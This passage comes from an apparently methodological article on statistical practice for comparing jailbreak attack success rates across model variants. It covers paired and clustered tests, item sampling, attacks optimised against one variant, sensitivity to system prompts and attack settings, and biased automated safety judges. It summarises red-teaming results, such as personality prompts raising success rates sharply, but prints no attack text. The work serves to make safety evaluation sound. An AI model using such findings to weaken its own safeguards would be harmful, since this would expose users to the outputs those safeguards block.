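The interval should be for the gap between the two ASRs, because separate intervals for each ASR ignore the pairing. In the running example, the separate intervals are about 25% to 82% and 14% to 51%, which overlap widely even though the interval for the gap excludes zero. Charts should state what their error bars show. Arawjo notes in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that AI developers often plot one standard error on either side of the estimate. Such a bar has only about a 68% chance of capturing the true value, but readers tend to treat it as nearly certain to do so.

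A report should also include comparisons that failed. The American Psychological Association's manual, as quoted in *High Impact = High Statistical Standards?*, lists "complete reporting of all tested hypotheses" among its minimum expectations, along with effect sizes and confidence intervals. AI research often doesn't meet this standard. Arawjo cites a survey in which only 16% of 445 benchmark papers used any statistical test. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None came with a margin stated in advance or with published item-level results for the tasks behind the claim. With those results, readers could count the discordant items and test the claim against their own margin.

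## What can a fixed set of items and attacks support?

A robustness comparison can support two kinds of claim. A fixed-item claim is that one variant is more robust on the specific items in the test set. A population claim is that it is more robust on an item population, the wider set of possible items that the test items represent. Population claims are usually more useful, but their estimates have a larger standard error, and they require an assumption about where the items came from. Both kinds of claim depend on how researchers built the attacks, chose the variants and judged the responses, and statistical tests on the results cannot correct mistakes made at those stages.

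### Two claims, two standard errors

For a fixed-item claim, only the trials are random. If researchers repeated the running example, the number of successes on each item would change, but the eight items would not. With K trials per variant on each of n items, the standard error of the gap is

√{Σ[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / K} / n,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two variants' ASRs on an item and the sum runs over all items. In the running example, this gives about 4.5 points for the gap of 21.25 points. The standard error for a population claim is about 5.2 points, because it also includes real differences between items in how much hardening helps.

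The two values are close because trial noise causes most of the variation in this example. With 500 trials per item instead of 20, the standard error for the fixed-item claim would fall to about 0.9 points, but the one for the population claim would fall only to about 2.5.

Kotawala says that if the tested items are not treated as a sample from a population, the gap between variants on those items is a fixed quantity and needs no hypothesis test. This is correct if a second run would give the same results. When trials are random, the observed gap only estimates the true gap on those items, so even a claim limited to them needs a test.

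The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test suits this claim because it compares the variants only within items. On item 4, for example, 16 of 40 trials succeeded, 10 of them against the base variant. If the variants were equally robust on that item, we would expect eight against the base variant. Over all eight items, we would expect 69 of the 138 successes to be against the base variant, with a standard deviation of 3.8. The observed number is 86, which is 4.5 standard deviations higher and gives the p-value of about 0.00001 reported earlier.

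A within-item permutation test reaches the same answer by simulation. It shuffles the labels "base" and "hardened" among each item's 40 trials, then recalculates the overall gap. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction. The test also works for graded results such as harm ratings.

Both tests can miss differences that cancel out across items. Suppose that on four of eight items, the attack succeeds 15 times out of 20 against the base variant and five times out of 20 against the hardened one, and that these results are reversed on the other four items. The overall gap is zero and both tests give p = 1, although Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.004 on each item. An analyst can detect such patterns by calculating a chi-squared statistic for each item and adding them up.

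### Are the items a random sample?

Miller argues for the population view because the questions in a test matter mainly as evidence of an underlying skill. If the questions are drawn at random from a hypothetical, infinite population, the score estimates that skill, and the standard error measures how much the score would vary with another draw. The same reasoning applies to robustness, since attackers are not limited to the requests in a public test set.

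The main objection is that researchers rarely draw items at random from any population. They write items by hand or from templates, then often keep only some. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) lists studies that used only 40, 50, 100 or 159 items from larger sets, and reports that many studies document their selection poorly or not at all.

Evidence also suggests that popular items do not resemble ordinary use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two public lists of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On two measures of text similarity, the items scored 0.18 and 0.19 when compared with each other, but only about 0.06 against the real queries. This does not show that the items are unlike real attacks, because most of the queries came from ordinary users. According to Kaur,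 no large public collection of real attacks exists to settle the question.

Some items may not belong to the population they are supposed to represent. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts from a published test set that were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules on political activities. They found that answering would clearly violate the rules for only one prompt, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A high ASR on such items is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

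The population view is more convincing when researchers actually sample the items. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges, drew 100 items at random from HarmBench's 400. Results from such a sample support a claim about the full list without further assumptions. For that claim, the standard error due to item sampling is about 13% smaller than the usual formula gives, because the sample contains a quarter of the list.

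In other cases, the standard error is still useful, but it only shows how much the gap would vary if the same people wrote another set of items in the same way. It doesn't cover the difference between their items and those that matter in use. In the running example, hardening lowers the ASR by an average of 6.7 points on items 1 to 3 and 30 points on items 4 to 8. If 90% of real attacks resembled the first three items, the gap would be about 9 points instead of 21.25. More items with the same mix would make the estimate of 21.25 points more precise without bringing it closer to 9.

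The same limit applies to a test in which every attack fails. Kaur calculates that zero successes on 520 independent items gives a 95% upper bound of 0.57% on the ASR. This bound applies to the population the items came from. Without an assumption that links the test items to real use, the result doesn't bound the ASR in deployment.

### Related items and clustered standard errors

Statisticians call a family of related items, such as paraphrases of one request, a cluster. Each extra item in a cluster adds less information than an unrelated item would.

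A common approximation for the effective number of items is

n / [1 + (m − 1)·ρ],

where m is the average size of a cluster and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. Kaur shows that even a weak correlation can matter. With 25 items per cluster and ρ = 0.1, the denominator is 3.4, so 520 items are worth about 153 independent ones. The upper bound after zero successes would then be roughly 2% instead of 0.57%. (Kaur treats this substitution as a rough guide and recommends a model of the clusters for the final interval.)

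In a paired comparison, ρ should be the correlation between the differences, not between the ASRs, because shared difficulty cancels in the subtraction.

Clustered standard errors handle the problem without a separate estimate of ρ. For paired data, Miller's formula is equivalent to the following steps:

1. Subtract the average difference from each item's difference.
2. Add up the results within each cluster.
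3. Square these sums, add them up, take the square root and divide by the number of items.

If the differences in a cluster tend to lie on the same side of the average, they reinforce each other in step 2 and the standard error rises. If they are unrelated, they partly cancel.

Suppose the running example consists of four requests with two paraphrases each (items 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8). The clustered standard error is 6.0 points, compared with 4.8 when the same formula treats every item as its own cluster. (The usual formula gives 5.2 because it divides by n − 1 when estimating the variance.) But the clustered formula is unreliable with only four clusters. Averaging the two differences for each request and treating the four averages as the data gives a standard error of 6.9 points and a 95% t-interval from about −1 to 43 points. The improvement is no longer significant, and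 a signed-rank test on four differences can never give a two-sided p-value below 0.125.

The effect of clustering varies widely between test sets. Miller reports that clustered standard errors were 1.1 times the ordinary ones on a set of reading-comprehension questions, 1.9 times on a set of mathematics problems translated into several languages, and three times on another reading test.

Kotawala found that treating the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro as clusters raised the number of unresolved gaps between adjacent models in the top ten of a public ranking from four to six out of nine. The most striking change was in the 6.6-point gap between the fourth- and fifth-ranked models. Detecting this gap requires 432 questions if all questions are independent, but 13,621 with subject clusters, which is more than the 12,032 available. The correlation within subjects was only 0.036 for this pair, but with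 about 859 questions per subject, it multiplied the requirement by 31.5.

The number of unresolved gaps depends on how the analyst defines the clusters. Splitting each subject in half gave five, grouping the questions into four difficulty levels gave nine, and grouping them at random gave four, as expected.

Whether the correction is appropriate also depends on the claim. It treats the 14 subjects as a sample from a larger population, which makes sense if the claim extends to subjects outside the benchmark. If the claim concerns only these 14, differences between subjects are part of the result and not a source of random error. The same applies to categories of harm in a robustness test. A developer who wants to know how a defence performs on seven specified categories need not treat them as clusters, but a claim about new kinds of harm rests on at most seven observations.

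### Attacks that favour one variant

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions for comparing ASRs meaningfully. Conceptual coherence requires that the quantities behind the ASRs are worth comparing, and measurement validity requires that the ASRs measure those quantities accurately. They liken a lack of coherence to a medical study that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. The study could have a very low p-value and still be worthless for comparing the treatments.

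A robustness comparison can fail in this way when researchers optimise the attack inputs against one variant and replay them on the other. Suppose the two variants are equally robust against inputs made specifically for them, but inputs made for one work less well on the other:

| | ASR, base | ASR, hardened |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs optimised against base | 60% | 35% |
| Inputs optimised against hardened | 35% | 60% |

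A study that included only the top row would find that hardening lowers the ASR by 25 points, while one that included only the bottom row would find the opposite. With enough items, both results would be highly significant, and both would correctly measure transfer, which is how well attacks built for one model work on another.

Transfer is the right quantity to measure if real attackers have access only to the base variant while preparing their inputs. If they can also optimise their inputs directly against the hardened variant, the relevant values are 60% and 60%. Researchers then need to optimise the inputs separately against each variant, with the same effort. The results can still be paired by item, since each item has the same underlying request.

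Replayed inputs can also work better than they did originally. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) optimised inputs against seven models in their default state, then replayed them on the same models under five system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation. These prompts gave the model a personality and had nothing to do with safety. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one of the five prompts led to a higher ASR than the default.

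That count is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if the default and the five prompts were interchangeable, one of the five would be expected to have the highest ASR in five sixths of the combinations, or 17.5 out of 21, ignoring ties. The size of some individual changes is better evidence. In one case, the ASR rose from 2% (1 of 50 items) to 58% (29 of 50). Even if the attack no longer succeeded on the original item, the exact McNemar p-value would be below 0.0000001, far too low to be explained by the number of comparisons.

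### How far prompt wording and attack settings move the ASR

Most studies measure robustness with one version of the surrounding prompt and one configuration of each attack. Other choices would often have been just as reasonable, so the published ASR is one of many values a study could have reported. Besides Park and colleagues, three recent studies show how much these values can differ.

Machado and colleagues attacked seven models on 520 items and added or removed parts of the prompt, such as an instruction to be cautious and harmless. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) used 100 items and varied the settings of two attacks. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on one model but changed implementation details, such as the conversation format, the system message and the model's numerical precision.

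| Study | Model | What changed | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machado and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Safety instruction present or absent | 22% or 31% |
| Machado and colleagues | Mistral-7B-Anthropic | Safety instruction present or absent | 8% or 17% |
| Park and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Default or one of five personality prompts | 2% to 58% |
| Park and colleagues | Llama 2 13B | One of 15 role prompts shared by users | 4% to 64% |
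| Maple and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Nine settings of one attack | 17% to 69% |
| Maple and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 36 settings of another attack | 0% to 81% |
| Beyer and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Implementation details | 47% to 85% |

These ranges are not directly comparable, because testing more settings usually gives a wider range. Some of the variation is chance, but probably not much. Machado and colleagues report ASRs of 22.1%, 23.1% and 24.2% for the same configuration of Llama 2 in three comparisons, presumably from separate runs. Changes of 8 or 9 points are much larger than that 2.1-point spread.

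Even the exact wording of an instruction affects the ASR. Park and colleagues wrote ten paraphrases of each personality prompt and tested them on Llama 2 13B. For each personality, the ASRs of the ten paraphrases had a standard deviation of about 5 to 8 points. Their average ASR was also 6 to 17 points higher than that of the original wording for all five personalities, so testing only the original prompts would have underestimated the ASR each time.

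If a change in settings raised the ASR of both variants by the same amount, it would not affect the gap between them. The more serious problem for a comparison is that models respond differently, and several of these studies contain examples:

- Under one attack in the study by Park and colleagues, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had ASRs of 88% and 90% by default. With a system prompt describing an extraverted personality, the ASRs were 80% and 38%. The default test suggests that the models are about equally robust, while the other gives a gap of 42 points, with an exact McNemar p-value of at most 0.0015 whatever the overlap between the items.
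- In the study by Maple and colleagues, Mistral-7B had a lower ASR than the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B in all nine settings of one attack. Under the other attack, Mistral-7B had the higher ASR, with an average of 16% against 7% and a maximum of 81% against 52%.
- Machado and colleagues found that the safety instruction lowered the ASR of Mistral-7B-Anthropic from 17% to 8% under one attack but raised it from 8% to 15% under another. Both changes were significant.

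A signed-rank test on the nine settings in the second example would give p = 0.004 in favour of Mistral-7B. But settings of one attack are related, just as paraphrases of one request are. The nine results show that the finding does not depend on a particular setting of that attack, but they provide little evidence about other attacks.

Implementation details can also distort a comparison between a model and its compressed copy. Beyer and colleagues measured an ASR of 71% for a version of Llama 3.1 8B with 8-bit weights, 14 points below the 85% they obtained with a common default setup. The default setup also used a different conversation format. With the same format and filtering as the compressed model, the 16-bit model had an ASR of 77%, so compression accounts for only 6 of the 14 points. A test on the item-level results would not reveal the mismatch, because it would treat the whole gap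 as a difference between the variants.

The number of attempts per prompt must also match. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that reported a 31% ASR for Llama 2 7B on 160 unmodified prompts, with one response per prompt. When they sampled 50 responses per prompt at a high temperature and counted a prompt as broken if any response succeeded, the ASR was 83%. The judges were not identical, but that is unlikely to explain the 52-point gap.

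Maple and colleagues recommend reporting the best and average ASR across all tested settings, along with the share of items on which at least one setting succeeded. For Mistral-7B, the best of the nine settings succeeded on 69% of items, but at least one of the three settings with the most attempts succeeded on 88%, so different settings succeed on different items. Adding settings can raise this share but cannot lower it, so a fair comparison must use the same settings for both variants.

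Researchers who want a single comparison can choose several attacks and settings in advance, average each item's results over them and apply the paired test to the averages. They should also publish the difference between variants for each attack, because the average can favor one variant even when some attacks favor the other. The settings also need to be ones where a difference could appear. In 15 of the 36 settings of the second attack, Mistral-7B had an ASR of 0%, so no hardened version of it could have shown an improvement in those settings.

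### Reusing the test items

Developers often try many versions of a defence on the same items and report the best one. The reported result is then too favourable, because the best version probably scored well partly by chance.

Suppose ten variants all have a true ASR of 30%. Researchers test each once on the same 100 items, and any two variants disagree on about 20 of them. On average, the lowest of the ten measured ASRs will be about 25%. If the researchers select that variant and the base variant's true ASR is also 30%, the selected variant will seem about 5 points more robust on average, even though none of the ten defences has any effect. With 1,000 items, the expected exaggeration is about 1.5 points.

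A correction for multiple comparisons, such as Holm's, makes researchers less likely to call this difference significant, but the estimate is still exaggerated. Researchers can avoid the exaggeration by choosing the variant on one set of items and measuring it on another. In the example, the selected variant would average 30% on the new items.

The reuse can also happen during training. Beyer and colleagues show that a model trained to resist attacks appears more robust when the test items come from, or closely resemble, its training data. The model may really be more robust on those items, so a fixed-item claim could be correct. The population claim fails because the developers changed the model in ways that favour those items, which are therefore no longer a fair sample, even if they were originally drawn at random.

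Beyer and colleagues recommend separate, predefined sets for training and testing. They also propose that new datasets include a small set for development, with the full set reserved for the main claims. They suggest that dataset creators release new test items regularly, for example every quarter. All paraphrases of a request should go into the same set, because otherwise the test set would contain near-copies of training items.

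### Judges that err unequally

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. It can miss a successful attack, or it can raise a false alarm by marking a failed attack as successful. If α is the true ASR, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured ASR is

(share of successes caught) × α + (false-alarm rate) × (1 − α).

Suppose the true ASR is 20% for both variants and the judge catches 90% of successes for each. If its false-alarm rate is 5% for one variant and 15% for the other, the measured ASRs are

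0.9 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 22% and 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 30%.

The gap of 8 points comes entirely from the judge. A larger test set makes the problem worse, because it reduces the random error but leaves the bias unchanged. Suppose the attacks succeed on the same 200 of 1,000 items for both variants, and the judge's errors are independent. McNemar's test would then typically give a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻⁹, even though the two variants are equally robust.

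A judge that is equally accurate on two models can still distort the comparison between them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both models have a true ASR of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured ASRs are 46% and 60%. To produce these figures, the judge must catch 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flag 16% of failed ones on the first model, compared with 90% and 30% on the second.

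A judge's error rates may differ between two variants that respond in different styles. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) found that changes in style alone could raise the share of harmful responses that a safety judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. At a true ASR of 20%, such a change would lower the measured ASR by almost 5 points, so a hardened variant that merely phrased its answers differently could appear more robust. Judge errors can also make a model appear less robust. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often marked a safe type of response from Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made this mistake with other models.

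*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four automated judges on responses from four models under five attacks, using 6,642 human labels. It reports that the judges' accuracy varied with the model and the attack, and was on average only slightly better than chance. People labelled only responses that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, so this result applies to difficult cases, with few of the obvious refusals that most judges recognise easily. The labels also cannot be used to estimate how many harmful responses that first judge missed.

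The study's counts imply that people considered 78% of the labelled responses harmless, but its text states that 78% were harmful. The counts are more likely to be right, since the paper also reports fewer responses at higher harm ratings. If so, almost four in five successes recorded by the first judge were false alarms.

False alarms also accumulate when an item counts as broken after one recorded success. If a judge has a 1% false-alarm rate and its errors are independent, an item that resists the attack in all 100 trials still has a 63% chance of being counted as broken.

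If researchers know the judge's error rates for each variant, they can correct the ASR by solving the formula for α:

α = (measured ASR − false-alarm rate) / (share of successes caught − false-alarm rate).

This turns the 22% and 30% above back into 20% each. The error rates must come from human labels of a random sample of each variant's responses, including those the judge marked as harmless. Ideally, the labelers should not know which variant produced which response.

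*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction that multiplies the measured ASR by the share of recorded successes that people confirm. This removes false alarms but does not add successes the judge missed. The share must also be measured separately for each variant. In the example, people would confirm 82% of the recorded successes for one variant and 60% for the other, so both corrected ASRs would be 18%. Using the pooled share of 69% for both would leave a false gap of 5.5 points.

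Correcting the ASR adds uncertainty. If the 15% false-alarm rate were estimated from 100 harmless responses, its standard error would be 3.6 points, which would contribute a standard error of about 3.8 points to the corrected ASR. That is nearly as large as the 4.5 points from the trials in the running example, and more trials would not reduce it.
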